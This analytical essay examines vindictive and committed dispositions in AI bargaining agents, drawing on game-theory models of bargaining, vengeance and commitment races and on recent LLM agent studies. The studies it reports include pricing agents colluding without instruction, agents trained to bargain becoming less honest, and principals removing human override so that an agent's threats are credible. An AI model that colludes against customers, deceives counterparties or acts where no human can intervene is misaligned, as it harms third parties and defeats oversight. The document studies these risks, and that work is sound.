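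In this model, the parties lose only the deal when bargaining breaks down, but a vindictive agent may do further damage. An original extension adds a loss of *L* to each party whenever the deal fails. When *k* is 1, the breakdown rate falls to 1/(2(1 + *L*)) because the parties become more careful, but each party's expected payoff also falls, to 1/(4(1 + *L*)). If the added loss equals the value of the whole pie, a quarter of deals fail and each party expects only 1/8. In the bargaining game in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019), by contrast, the probability of conflict can rise or fall as conflict becomes more damaging.

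Breakdown becomes more likely as the number of parties grows. In Rasmusen's model with *k* equal to 1, the breakdown rate is 67% with three parties and 90% with ten. Each party's own share is small, so most of what it puts at risk belongs to the others. In equilibrium, each of ten parties expects a hundredth of the pie, compared with the tenth it would get if none were tough.

The harm a breakdown does also depends on whether it is final. Rasmusen considers talks that restart after each failure, so the parties lose only time. His formulas imply that, with a discount rate of 10% per round, about 77% of rounds fail but each party still expects 0.38 of the pie, compared with 0.25 when failure is final. An agent that walks out and later returns may therefore do less harm than one that destroys the deal, even if it walks out more often.

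### Does selection weed out tough agents?

Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, showed that softer agents need not replace tough ones, even though tough agents lose many deals. Their model uses the indirect evolutionary approach and assumes that opponents can see how tough an agent is. For the class of bargaining procedures they study, all the agents who remain in the long run are moderately tough.

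A follow-up paper, *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences* (Heifetz, Segev and Talley, 2004), looks at biases that distort how negotiators see a deal's value to themselves. An example of our own, not taken from the paper, shows how such a bias can be profitable. A machine's cost to its seller and its value to its buyer are each equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $100. The parties trade at the midpoint between the cost and the value as their agents see them, and don't trade if the cost seems higher than the value. A tough agent for the seller sees the cost as $10 higher than it is, and a tough agent for the buyer sees the value as $10 lower.

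With two plain agents, each side earns $8.33 on average per meeting. If only the seller's agent is tough, the seller earns $10.13 and the buyer $6.08. If both are tough, the price moves back to the true midpoint and each side earns $7.47, which makes this another Prisoner's Dilemma. In that case 36% of worthwhile trades fail, but they are the least valuable ones, so a bias of $10 reduces the parties' combined gains by only about 10%. A much larger bias would start to prevent valuable trades, which helps explain how selection could favour moderation.

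The losses can be far greater in other bargaining procedures. In a Nash demand game, each side names the share it wants, and both get their shares if the demands are compatible and nothing if they aren't. Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, found that tough behaviour survives in a two-stage version of this game, and that almost all of the surplus may be wasted.

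A simpler one-stage version shows how so much value can be lost. Some agents always demand 70% and the rest always demand 30%, a mixture that Rasmusen mentions as one of many equilibria. The modest agents always get 30%. The greedy ones get 70% from modest agents and nothing from each other, so they earn the same average as the modest ones when 57% of the population is greedy. Every agent then averages 30%, so each pair gets an average of 60% of the total value and the other 40% is lost.

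A newcomer that demands half can't fix this. It gets half from modest agents but nothing from greedy ones, for an average of about 21%, so it dies out. If the two demands are 90% and 10% instead, 80% of the value is lost. The loss approaches 100% as the greedy demand approaches 100%.

Poulsen found that selection in the ultimatum game removes all tough behaviour as long as the proposer can't see whether the responder is committed to refusing low offers. This result may be fragile, because Konrad and Morath (2016) found that under incomplete information, responders to take-it-or-leave-it offers evolve to refuse some offers that would benefit them. Proposers may respond with better offers, but trade still breaks down more often than between agents that care only about material payoff.

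The same trade-off appears in work on war. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (Little and Zeitzoff, 2017) applies the same evolutionary approach to a standard bargaining model, but lets the actors' attitudes to conflict differ from its material effect on them. In this model, "irrational" toughness brings better bargains but also more wasteful conflict, and the biases that evolve inevitably lead to conflict.

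This trade-off can arise when the other side knows only roughly how tough an agent is. In an original example, a proposer divides a pie with an agent that refuses any offer below some minimum. If the minimum is equally likely to be anywhere between 20% and 60%, the proposer does best to offer 60%, which the agent always accepts. If the range is 40% to 80%, the best offer is 70%, and the agent refuses it a quarter of the time. The proposer accepts this risk because it would keep less on average if it offered enough to satisfy the toughest agents. The agent's principal gets a higher offer than before but a lower average share, 52.5% instead of 60%, so the principal has made its agent too tough.

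Here a single vindictive agent can cause fights with a plain one, which the assumptions of the ten-unit game ruled out. Peace is also unusually easy because there is a sharp upper limit on the minimum an agent will accept. If very tough agents were possible, but rarer the tougher they were, the proposer would always take some risk of refusal.

### Stubborn agents that agree

Stubbornness need not lead to conflict, as Ellingsen showed in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (1997). In the model, obstinate agents make the same demand whoever they face, while sophisticated agents adapt to what they expect the other to do. Agents may be able to recognise each other's strategies. When everyone knows the size of the pie, selection favours obstinate agents that insist on at least half, and every deal ends in an equal split.

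These agents are as unyielding as Kokotajlo's, but they share a standard for dividing the total, and their demands add up to exactly what is available. In such a population, an agent that demands 60% gets nothing. This result is encouraging for AI agents that bargain over a known sum of money, where half is an obvious standard. It is less encouraging when the parties value the same things differently, as in the machine-time example, where dividing the hours equally does not divide the gains equally.

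Uncertainty about the pie also weakens the result. Suppose, in another original example, the pie is worth either 8 or 12, with equal probability, and agents must fix their demands before they know which. Two agents that each demand 5, half the average pie, fail to agree whenever the pie is worth 8, so each averages 2.5. A flexible agent that takes whatever the other leaves would get 3 or 7 against an agent that demands 5, for an average of 5.

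Flexibility is therefore useful, but it also makes greed profitable. An agent that demands 7 always gets it from a flexible one, leaving the flexible agent with 1 or 5, while two agents that both demand 7 never agree. Ellingsen likewise found that sophisticated agents appear once the environment is noisy enough, and that their flexibility attracts greedy agents, which makes conflict possible again.

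### Countries that choose warlike leaders

Selection is only a stand-in for a principal that deliberately chooses an agent's disposition. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models that choice more directly. Two countries choose leaders, who then decide between war and peace. War costs each country part of its wealth, and the winner takes part of the loser's wealth. One country can pay the other to keep the peace under a binding agreement.

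A leader's bias is the share of his country's gains from war that goes to him, divided by his share of what the country has at stake. An unbiased leader has a bias of 1. A leader who expects extra plunder, glory or power from a victory has a higher one. A principal chooses such a leader for the same reason as a vindictive agent, which is that others will pay to avoid a fight with him. But his bias is not vindictiveness, because he may attack a country that has done him no wrong.

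Two unbiased leaders never go to war in this model. War wastes wealth, so if one of them would gain by attacking, the other can afford to pay him not to.

In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, two countries each have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each side 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. An unbiased leader will pay up to 10 to avoid war, while a leader with a bias of 3 needs at least 10 to keep the peace. If one leader is unbiased and the other has a bias of 3, the unbiased leader pays 10, leaving the biased leader's country with 110 and the other with 90. If both leaders have a bias of 3, war is unavoidable.

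Jackson and Morelli describe this as a Hawk-Dove game, which is another name for Chicken. At a bias of exactly 3, however, the country that pays has nothing to gain by giving way, since it can expect 90 in a war as well. A slightly less warlike leader removes the tie. By a calculation from their formulas, a leader with a bias of 2.5 accepts a payment of 8:

| Leaders | First country expects | Second country expects |
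|---|---|---|
| Both unbiased | 100 | 100 |
| First has a bias of 2.5, second unbiased | 108 | 92 |
| Both have a bias of 2.5 | 90 | 90 |

A country facing a warlike leader now does better with an unbiased leader, who gets it 92 rather than 90. The model therefore only partly supports the worry that everyone will adopt vindictive dispositions. Jackson and Morelli prove that a peaceful equilibrium always exists when each country has some chance of winning. In every such equilibrium, at least one leader is biased towards war and neither is biased against it. They do not prove that both countries will choose warlike leaders and fight.

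Equilibria with war can also exist if each country's expected spoils exceed its direct cost of fighting, as in the example, where the expected spoils are 20 and the cost is 10. Suppose both countries choose leaders with a bias of 10. Each leader now wants a payment of 17 to keep the peace. An unbiased leader would pay at most 10, so neither country can prevent war by switching to one, and neither has a reason to switch.

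Jackson and Morelli find these equilibria less plausible, because a country would choose such an extreme leader only if it expected the other to do the same. If one country chooses first and the other sees its choice, they avoid war. Two developers that release their agents without knowing each other's plans would lack this protection.

War becomes harder to avoid when countries must choose leaders before they know the circumstances. In another example, the first country chooses its leader openly, but nobody knows whether the winner of a war would take 40 or 60. A leader with a bias of 3 will accept 10 if the spoils are 40. If they are 60, he insists on about 17, which the other country refuses, so they fight. A leader with a bias of 2 never causes a war, but he gets only 5 if the spoils are 40.

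The first country does better with the more dangerous leader whenever the chance that the spoils will be 40 is above 80% (original calculation). It then knowingly accepts up to a 20% risk of war, even though the other country's leader is unbiased. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it had to give an agent one disposition for many different negotiations. A level of vindictiveness that wins concessions in most of them could cause a fight in the rest.

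The ability to make binding peace agreements is part of the problem. If countries could not pay each other for peace, each would want an unbiased leader, because a biased one would only start wars that its citizens would rather avoid. Once they can pay, a warlike leader brings in payments from the other country. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, a later extension of the model, considers leaders who stay in power for a long time. In this version, a country that can choose its leader always picks one biased towards war. War sometimes breaks out only after a long delay, so years of peace under such a leader would not show that the choice was safe.

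## When does universal adoption do no harm, or help?

Universal adoption looked harmful in the ten-unit example partly because plain agents peacefully took 5 units each. They won't always behave this well. If a plain agent can take delivery and then refuse to pay without consequences, it has no reason to pay.

Suppose that plain agents in the ten-unit example prey on one another, and that attacks and precautions leave each party with 3.5 units instead of 5. (These figures are original and illustrative.) Two vindictive agents fight with probability *q* and otherwise leave each other alone, because each expects the other to retaliate. If *q* is 10%, each party expects 4.1 units, which is more than the 3.5 it would get if everyone had plain agents.

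Deterrence makes universal adoption better than living with predation only if the risk of a fight is below 1/6, or about 17%, where 5 − 9*q* equals 3.5. But if a vindictive agent still gets 7 against a plain one and leaves it 3, all parties will adopt at any risk below 22%. At a risk of 20%, for example, everyone adopts and expects 3.2, which is worse than living with predation.

### Trust backed by revenge

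*Equilibrium vengeance* (Friedman and Singh, 2009) makes the clearest case for vengeance, using a model of trust. An investor decides whether to trust a partner, who can then cooperate or cheat. An ordinary investor can't do anything about cheating, but a vengeful one gets satisfaction from harming a cheat. The strength of that motive is *v*, and each unit of harm reduces the investor's own payoff by *c*.

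| What happens | Investor gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| The investor does not trust | 0 | 0 |
| The partner cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| The partner cheats a plain investor | −1 | 2 |
| The partner cheats a vengeful investor | −1 − *v* | 2 − *v*/*c* |

The last row follows from how much harm the investor chooses to do. Its satisfaction from an amount of harm *h* is *v* times the logarithm of *h*, so further harm adds satisfaction at the rate *v*/*h*. The investor adds harm until this rate equals *c*, the cost per unit of harm. It therefore does *v*/*c* of harm and spends *v* in total. Cheating leaves the partner with 2 − *v*/*c* and cooperating gives it 1, so it does better by cooperating when *v* is greater than *c*. With plain investors, partners would always cheat, so nobody would trust them and everyone would get nothing.

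Friedman and Singh then allow for mistakes. In their numerical example, *c* is 0.5 and vengeful investors have a *v* of 2, so cheating one of them leaves the partner with −2. Each player does the opposite of what it intended 5% of the time, and partners misjudge an investor's type 10% of the time. If more than 75% of investors are vengeful, all investors trust and partners try to cooperate with all of them. Plain investors then earn 0.855 on average and vengeful ones 0.760, because the vengeful ones give up some of their earnings to punish partners who cheat by accident.

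In a reversal of the ten-unit example, each investor here would like to stay plain while the others are vengeful, because vengeful investors protect plain ones. If too many stay plain, partners start to cheat those who look plain, and being vengeful becomes the better choice again. In the long run the two types coexist and earn the same. A calculation from Friedman and Singh's formulas, with the same costs and mistakes but fairly good perception (a precision of 0.5 in their model), gives a population in which about 71% of investors are vengeful. Investors then earn about 0.75 and partners about 0.90, while both would earn close to zero without vengeance.

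This result holds only if partners have some idea of who is vengeful, mistakes are not too common, and there are enough vengeful investors to begin with. The highest tolerable rate of mistakes is about 23% at a precision of 0.5, and about 13% when perception is much poorer. If there are almost no vengeful investors, partners cheat everyone, and a lone vengeful investor only adds to its losses by taking revenge. Friedman and Singh suggest that vengefulness might first take hold in small groups.

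An avenger also needs something it can use against the cheat. In *Hold-up*, Dufwenberg, Smith and Van Essen (2009) studied partners who demand a larger share after the other side has made an investment it can't take back. They predicted that the investor's desire for revenge would reduce this problem only if the investor controlled the proceeds, and their experiment with human subjects supported the prediction. An AI supplier that can cut off a customer's access is in a much better position to punish a cheat than one that has already handed everything over.

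The most important restriction in Friedman and Singh's model is that only investors can be vengeful. A partner that suffers revenge never retaliates, although a vindictive one might, especially if it had cheated by accident.

### When both sides can take revenge

Mutual vengefulness can still restrain violence. Amegashie and Runkel (2012), in *The Paradox of Revenge in Conflicts*, modelled two factions that fight in two periods and both want revenge for the damage they suffer. The desire for revenge makes them fight harder in the second period, but fear of the other's revenge gives each a reason to do less damage in the first. In some of their examples the fear has the stronger effect, and the factions put less total effort into fighting than they would if neither wanted revenge. This is more likely when the desire for revenge responds strongly to the damage done and when the factions are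 unequal.

Their earlier working paper, *The Paradoxes of Revenge in Conflicts* (Amegashie and Runkel, 2008), shows that the effect could be large but is uncertain. In its model, factions fight over the same resource indefinitely. The more damage a faction has suffered, the more it values winning, although memories of that damage fade. In a numerical example with equally strong factions, each exerts an effort of 5 if neither wants revenge. If both want revenge and foresee how the other will respond, effort can settle at about 0.07, 0.16 or 8.1, and the model does not determine which. When factions instead fix their plans in advance and ignore each other's responses, any steady level of effort they reach is higher with revenge than without it.

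The answer also depends on whether we count the satisfaction of revenge as a benefit. In *Conflict Under Incapacitation and Revenge*, Mukherjee (2024) studied a two-period conflict in which damage increases the desire for revenge but reduces the ability to take it. Two equally strong sides can both be better off with revenge if neither has badly damaged the other. However, these payoffs include the pleasure of revenge, which a principal doesn't share with its agent. Mukherjee's formulas imply that equally strong sides always put more total effort into the conflict when they want revenge, but the prize stays the same, so both are worse off in material terms.

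These models show that vengeance can deter a first attack, but they give little reason to expect deterrence in general. Chen and Siqueira (2022) likewise found that revenge worsens a conflict in some circumstances and prevents an attack in others.

Successful deterrence has a hidden danger, particularly for AI systems. Macé and colleagues point out that if agents learn to cooperate in training because they fear permanent punishment, they never carry out that punishment during training. Training therefore cannot correct a punishment that is far too harsh. The agents would look peaceful until an accident or misunderstanding triggered it.

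### Sellers that fear a price war

In the Cournot duopoly, spite was profitable because a firm cut its sales when its rival sold more. Economists call actions strategic substitutes when one side's best response to the other doing more is to do less. Prices are usually strategic complements, meaning that if one seller cuts its price, the other's best response is to cut its own too.

A generally spiteful agent is a poor choice for a seller that competes on price. It would cut prices to hurt the rival, the rival would follow, and the seller would lose from both cuts. A vindictive agent cuts its price only if the rival undercuts it first. A rival that expects this retaliation has good reason not to undercut, so both prices can stay high.

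In the same market as before, production costs nothing and the price customers will pay is 1 minus total sales. (This calculation is original.) Suppose the sellers now name prices and customers buy from whichever is cheaper. In a single round, plain agents undercut each other until the price is zero. The sellers earn nothing, and customers gain 0.5, which is the total they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay.

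The two sellers would make the most money together at a price of 0.5. At that price each earns 0.125 a round, but either could double this for one round by charging slightly less. A price war at zero would then cost the seller who undercut 0.125 a round, so a rival known to fight for two rounds is enough to deter undercutting.

| | Each seller | Customers | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agents in a single round | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
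| Vindictive agents that never need to retaliate | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

Universal adoption helps the sellers and harms everyone else. Customers lose more than the sellers gain because some customers stop buying. In the Cournot duopoly, by contrast, customers gained more from spite than the firms lost.

Agents without a vindictive disposition can also keep prices high if they expect to compete for long enough, so the disposition makes the most difference when the relationship is short.

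Some evidence suggests that pricing agents built on language models respond to the prospect of retaliation. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a study by Fish and colleagues in which such agents charged more than the competitive price although nobody had told them to collude. When the researchers inserted concerns about price wars into the agents' written plans, prices rose significantly. The agents also tended to raise or lower their prices after their competitors did, which is consistent with rewarding high prices and punishing cuts.

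High prices of this kind may not last when agents differ. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of identical agents that cared about future profits kept prices high, with a price elevation of 57% for one recent closed-source model. Differences between the agents generally weakened collusion. But a difference in model size alone did little to prevent collusion and sometimes helped it, because the smaller model followed the larger one's price. A simple instruction to avoid collusion also changed the agents' behaviour.

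Neither paper shows that the agents were vindictive. An agent that punishes price cuts may only be trying to protect its profits, and one that tries to avoid a price war needn't want revenge. But the experiments suggest that a seller could benefit if its competitors' agents expected its agent to retaliate.

### When the advantage cancels out

Universal adoption can also be neutral. A party gains if it alone distorts its agent's aims, but if every party does so, they all end up exactly where they started. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, proved this for a class of games between learning agents, such as programs that bid for online advertising. Each user tells its agent how much the possible outcomes are worth, and the agents then play the same game many times. Each agent learns to do about as well as it could have done by always playing the single action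 that was best in hindsight. The agents never try to threaten or punish each other, but their users can misreport what they want.

In one of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, the first user wants both agents to pick the same option and the second wants them to pick different ones. Each cell lists the first user's payoff first.

| | Second agent picks A | Second agent picks B |
|---|---|---|
| First agent picks A | 2, −1 | −1, 1 |
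| First agent picks B | −1, 3 | 1, −1 |

If the users are honest, then in the long run the first agent picks A two-thirds of the time and the second picks it 40% of the time. If the first user instead tells their agent that the payoff when both pick A is 1 rather than 2, A becomes less attractive to the first agent. The second agent can then pick A more often before the first agent would start to favour A and take advantage. The second agent ends up picking A half of the time, which is good for the first user, who still gets 2 when both pick A.

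The second user can do something similar by misreporting the 3:

| First user reports | Second user reports | First user's average payoff | Second user's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (true) | 3 (true) | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 3 (true) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 (true) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Both users would be happy with the fourth row, but each can do better by changing their report again. The last row is the only one where neither can gain from a change, and there both are back to what they would have earned by being honest.

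A little algebra shows why. Let *p* be how often the first agent picks A and *q* how often the second does (*q* is not the fight risk here). The first user's true average payoff is

5*pq* − 2*p* − 2*q* + 1.

When both users are honest, *q* settles at 2/5. The terms containing *p* then cancel, leaving a payoff of 1 − 2*q*, which is 1/5. When the users choose their reports strategically, the first user's report affects only *q* and the second user's affects only *p*. The first user has no reason to change its report only if its payoff doesn't depend on *q*. That happens when *p* is 2/5, and the payoff is then 1 − 2*p*, which is also 1/5. The same reasoning applies to the second user. More generally, any payoff of the form *Apq* + *Bp* + *Cq* + *D* equals *D* − *BC*/*A* in both cases.

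Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this holds for all games in which two users with opposed interests each have two options and neither agent can settle on a single option. A user has a reason to lie unless honest reports would lead the two agents to pick their first options equally often. But if the act of lying itself reduces a user's payoff at all, both users end up worse off than if both had reported honestly.

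In a Cournot market, a firm can tell its agent that its costs are lower than they are, which works like rewarding a manager for sales in Fershtman and Judd's model. A firm gains if it does this alone. When both firms do it in Kolumbus and Nisan's example, each loses 28% of its profit. But if one firm has much lower costs, it may drive its rival out of the market and end up better off.

Misreporting can also help both users. In another example, the first user has an option that is better for it whatever the second agent does. With honest reports, the first user's agent always picks that option, and the user earns 2. If the first user overstates the value of its other option, its agent picks that one instead, and the second agent responds in a way that benefits both users. If the second user misreports as well, the first can earn almost 3, and the second also does better than if both had reported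 honestly.

The neutral result concerns agents that never retaliate, so misreporting cannot lead to the destructive fights that cause the losses in the ten-unit example. It therefore does not show that vindictive dispositions are harmless, but it does show that every party can have a reason to distort its agent's aims without anyone ending up worse off.

### Does punishment help groups of people?

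Experiments with people can test whether punishment does more good than harm, though they usually vary whether people can punish, not how vengeful they are. Amegashie and Runkel cite an experiment by Fehr and Gächter (2000) as evidence that punishment driven by emotion is credible and can make people better off. Two experiments from 2008 had less encouraging results.

Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008), in *Winners Don't Punish*, had 104 people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. In each round, a player could cooperate, paying 1 unit to give the other 2 (or 3 in a second version), or defect, taking 1 unit from the other. Some players could also punish, paying 1 unit to make the other lose 4. After each round there was a three-in-four chance of another.

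People cooperated more when they could punish, but on average they earned no more than those who couldn't, because the punishments used up the gains from cooperation. The highest earners tended not to punish at all. This doesn't prove that punishing made people poorer, since those with uncooperative partners had more reason to punish and would have earned less anyway.

Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games*, studied what happens when people can retaliate against those who punish them. Groups of four decided how much to contribute to a project that benefited every member. In one version, nobody could punish. In another, people could punish after seeing what each member had contributed. In a third, those who had been punished could then punish back.

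People avenged about a quarter of all punishments. The prospect of revenge made cooperative members less willing to punish those who contributed little, so cooperation collapsed, and groups earned less than those in which nobody could punish. Friedman and Singh's model leaves out the possibility that revenge, though it may discourage cheating, can also discourage people from enforcing the rules.

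### How to judge a particular setting

Whether universal adoption would do harm in a particular setting depends partly on what plain agents would do to each other there. If the two purchasing agents that had to split a saving of $100,000 were plain agents, they would probably reach a deal and, if they had an enforceable contract, keep it. There is no predation to deter, so vindictive dispositions can only change how the saving is split and add a risk of losing the order.

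Suppose instead that a supplier's agent has to deliver data before the customer pays, and that no court will enforce the debt. A plain customer would take the data and keep the money, so the supplier never delivers. Vindictiveness could help both sides by making the trade possible. It helps if each party's losses from predation or missed trades would be greater than the probability of a fight multiplied by the loss from a fight.

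The risk of a fight depends on whether the other side yields or escalates. A customer whose agent pays when it expects the supplier to cut off access to the data will rarely face retaliation. If the agent would instead treat the cut-off as a wrong and attack the supplier's systems in return, a single late payment could cost both companies far more than the data was worth.

Any assessment of price competition should also include the customers, who have no say in which agents the sellers use. If two sellers' agents expect each other to escalate, they may never start a price war, which benefits the sellers but leaves their customers paying higher prices.

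## Does the ease of installing dispositions in AI create an arms race?

People can't become vengeful at will, even when it would help them in a negotiation. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo points out that even Inigo Montoya, the fictional swordsman who devotes his life to revenge, did so only after someone murdered his father. A developer might be able to make an AI system vengeful just by changing its code, for example by adding a rule such as "grim trigger", under which an agent cooperates until the other side cheats and then punishes that side forever.

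If vindictiveness is easy to install in AI agents, many parties may install it. But a disposition that takes minutes to install may also take minutes to fake or delete, in which case the threat of retaliation gives nobody a reason to make concessions.

### Committing before thinking

Kokotajlo's argument is mainly about timing. It concerns agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless it has enough of a reputation to protect. Whichever agent commits first can therefore dictate much of what the other does.

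Whether an agent commits first depends on what it knows. If it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, it comes second, regardless of which commitment was made earlier. Thinking for longer can therefore be a disadvantage, because an agent that studies its rivals may discover commitments it then has to work around. All the agents would do better if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest.

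Suppose two developers each plan to release a vindictive agent for the ten-unit game (the figures here are this report's own). Each can release its agent at once, with a crude idea of what counts as a wrong, or first study what should count as one. If both study it, their agents fight 2% of the time and each developer expects 4.82 units. If both rush, their agents fight 20% of the time and each developer expects 3.2. If only one rushes, the other finds out in time and makes its own agent give way, so the one that rushed gets 7 and the other gets 3.

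Each developer does better by rushing, whatever the other does. If the other holds back, rushing raises its payoff from 4.82 to 7, and if the other rushes, from 3 to 3.2. Both therefore rush and get 3.2 each, although both would get 4.82 if neither rushed. If rushing raised the risk of a fight above 22%, the game would be Chicken instead.

Kokotajlo doubts that intelligence alone would prevent an arms race, because a system faces pressure to commit early, before it is wise enough to choose well. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans. Kokotajlo answers that AI systems could more easily make their commitments credible, that some may be harder to retaliate against, and that concern for reputation may restrain them less. Humans also fight a good deal where no authority keeps order.

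These reasons to worry about a race aren't evidence that one has begun. Kokotajlo describes the essay's claims as "weakly held" and says that reputation outweighs the advantage of moving first in most ordinary dealings, where the stakes are low. A purchasing agent that deals with the same suppliers every month is one example. The argument for a race applies best to powerful systems that can rewrite themselves and expect to meet rivals in a few very important encounters.

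### Assistants that commit fastest

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) extends the worry to ordinary products. It predicts that many providers will offer competing assistants and that an "arms race" could develop in the commitments those assistants can make. In one example, Rita and Robert want to eat at different restaurants. If Rita's assistant can commit to her choice first, Robert has to accept it or find a way around the assistant. From the user's point of view, the most successful assistants will therefore be "those that commit the *fastest* and the *hardest*". Over time, Robert may trust Rita less without either of them realising that the assistant is to blame.

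This prediction applies to commitments in general, and vindictiveness is only one way to make them. If Rita's assistant pays a nonrefundable deposit, it commits her without being vindictive. Commitment also creates opportunities, according to the same work, because assistants that can make verifiable promises could reach agreements that people can't reach on their own. Parties are more likely to turn to vindictiveness when they can't pay a deposit or sign a contract and can only threaten harm.

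Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) add in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene. If so, a principal who wants others to believe its agent's threats has a reason to give up the power to overrule the agent. The second company in the purchasing example could take that power away from its manager, but then nobody could stop the agent from making a mistake.

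### How to give an agent a disposition

The simplest way to install a disposition in an AI agent is to write an instruction. The experiments with pricing agents showed that a little added text can change how an agent behaves. But a user can undo an instruction about as easily as add one.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, should make a more lasting change. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters that learned to bargain from rewards based on the economic result of each deal. It began with naive haggling and learned sophisticated persuasion. On test cases not used in training, it earned more than twice the reward of much larger models, including a version of GPT-5.4 set to reason at length. It kept its advantage against stronger counterparts that it had not met in training,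 and against hostile ones.

A developer therefore doesn't need one of the largest models to produce a formidable negotiator. But the training produced skill at bargaining, and the results do not show whether the agent would retaliate even when doing so left it worse off. A developer who wanted that would have to reward it, and would need a way to check that the agent would still retaliate when the losses were real.

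Developers can also steer a model's traits by altering its internal activity while it runs. This requires access to the model's internals, which customers who rent a closed model over the internet usually don't have.

A developer may also install a disposition by accident. Hammond and colleagues think evolution plausibly selected for vengefulness in humans, and that training could do the same to AI systems that compete with one another. They are particularly concerned about training that scores agents relative to others. Suppose a purchasing agent is rewarded in training for the size of its lead over its counterpart. Accepting $10,000 of a $100,000 saving would leave it $80,000 behind, while wrecking the deal would leave the two even. It therefore refuses, as the vindictive agent did, although its disposition is strictly general spite rather than vindictiveness.

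AI models also learn from text written by people and may pick up vengefulness from it. Selection continues after a model's release, as users switch to agents that get them better deals, and developers copy those agents and drop the others. Hammond and colleagues note that AI systems can change far faster than biological ones, because developers can update a model's parameters efficiently and recombine software almost at will.

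*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of AI bargaining agents, shows how competitive training can produce a trait that nobody requested. Researchers trained agents to maximise their own side's payoff. Whether trained as buyer or seller, the agents became stronger bargainers but less honest, even though the training penalised them for moving too far from the original model. When one trained model played both sides, the two copies reached a lopsided outcome rather than a fair middle price, and they produced less total value than untrained agents did.

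The study closely parallels the adoption game, with deception in place of vindictiveness. Deception strengthens the side that has it, but total value falls when both sides train together. Greed seems to have a similar effect, since *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) reports worse results when every AI player is greedy. Neither study shows that selection produces a motive for revenge.

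Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes which suggests that the same competitive pressure can also have quite different effects depending on the starting model. Groups of AI agents played a social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit strategies that had worked. Agents based on Claude cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. Those based on GPT-4 started at about 70% and became less cooperative, while those based on Gemini often cooperated less than 60% of the time. These models are now old, and Hammond and colleagues list it as an open question whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict.

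The experiments above come from researchers who wanted to understand or improve bargaining. In their chapters on selection and commitment, Hammond and colleagues do not describe any developer deliberately making an AI agent vindictive. The nearest case they give is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated the country's leaders. Perimeter had no motives, but it did what a principal might want a vindictive agent to do, which was to make retaliation credible even when retaliating could no longer benefit the system's owners.

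### How low does the cost have to be?

The installation cost *k* is what a party pays to give its agent the disposition and make others believe in it. To see how much this cost matters, take the ten-unit game with a fight risk of 10% and subtract *k* from the payoff of every party that adopts. (These calculations are original.)

| A party's own agent | Other agent is plain | Other agent is vindictive |
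|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 3 |
| Vindictive | 7 − *k* | 4.1 − *k* |

If *k* is above 2, a plain agent does better against either kind of opponent, so nobody adopts. If *k* is below 1.1, a vindictive agent does better against either kind, so everyone adopts. Between these values the game is Chicken, and a party gains by adopting only if enough others stay plain. When a share *p* of the parties adopts, plain agents average 5 − 2*p* and vindictive ones average 7 − 2.9*p* − *k*. The two averages are equal when *p* = (2 − *k*)/0.9.

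| Installation cost | Share of parties that adopt | Share of all meetings that end in a fight | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 0% | 0% | 5.00 |
| 1.8 | 22% | 0.5% | 4.56 |
| 1.5 | 56% | 3% | 3.89 |
| 1.1 | 100% | 10% | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 10% | 3.60 |
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 4.10 |

As the cost falls from 2 to 1.1, adoption goes from nobody to everybody. Fights become more common, and the average payoff drops from 5 to 3. Below 1.1, further reductions save the parties money without causing more fights, but even free installation raises the average payoff only to 4.1. A measure that made installation slightly more expensive could therefore leave the parties worse off. If installation had been free, the measure would have to raise the cost above about 1.6 to make them better off.

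Whether adoption is worthwhile depends on the cost per deal, *k*. Suppose that training and testing a vindictive agent costs the equivalent of 5,000 units. If the agent handles 2,000 deals, *k* is 2.5 and the investment can't be worthwhile, but at 10,000 deals *k* falls to 0.5. One AI model can represent thousands of principals at once, far more than a human negotiator can. The companies with the most customers would therefore be the first to find adoption worthwhile.

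Easy installation doesn't always lead every party to adopt, however. At a fight risk of 40%, only 56% of parties adopt even when installation is free. Ease of installation also affects who can benefit from delegation, a much older practice. Heifetz and colleagues point out that their theorem applies to delegation as well as evolution, so in almost every game of the kind they study, a player can gain by hiring a delegate whose preferences differ from its own. Finding a human delegate with exactly the right temper is difficult, but AI might let far more parties try this.

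### A threat that anyone can imitate

The calculation so far depends on others recognising a vindictive agent. The principal could instead keep a plain agent and have it claim to be vindictive.

Suppose a plain agent in the ten-unit game meets an agent that makes this claim. The plain agent gets 3 if it gives way. If it insists on an even split, it gets 5 if the claim is false and −4 if the claim is true, because they then fight. It does better to give way whenever the chance that the claim is true is above 2/9, or about 22%, so it should give way even if it thinks three out of four such claims are false.

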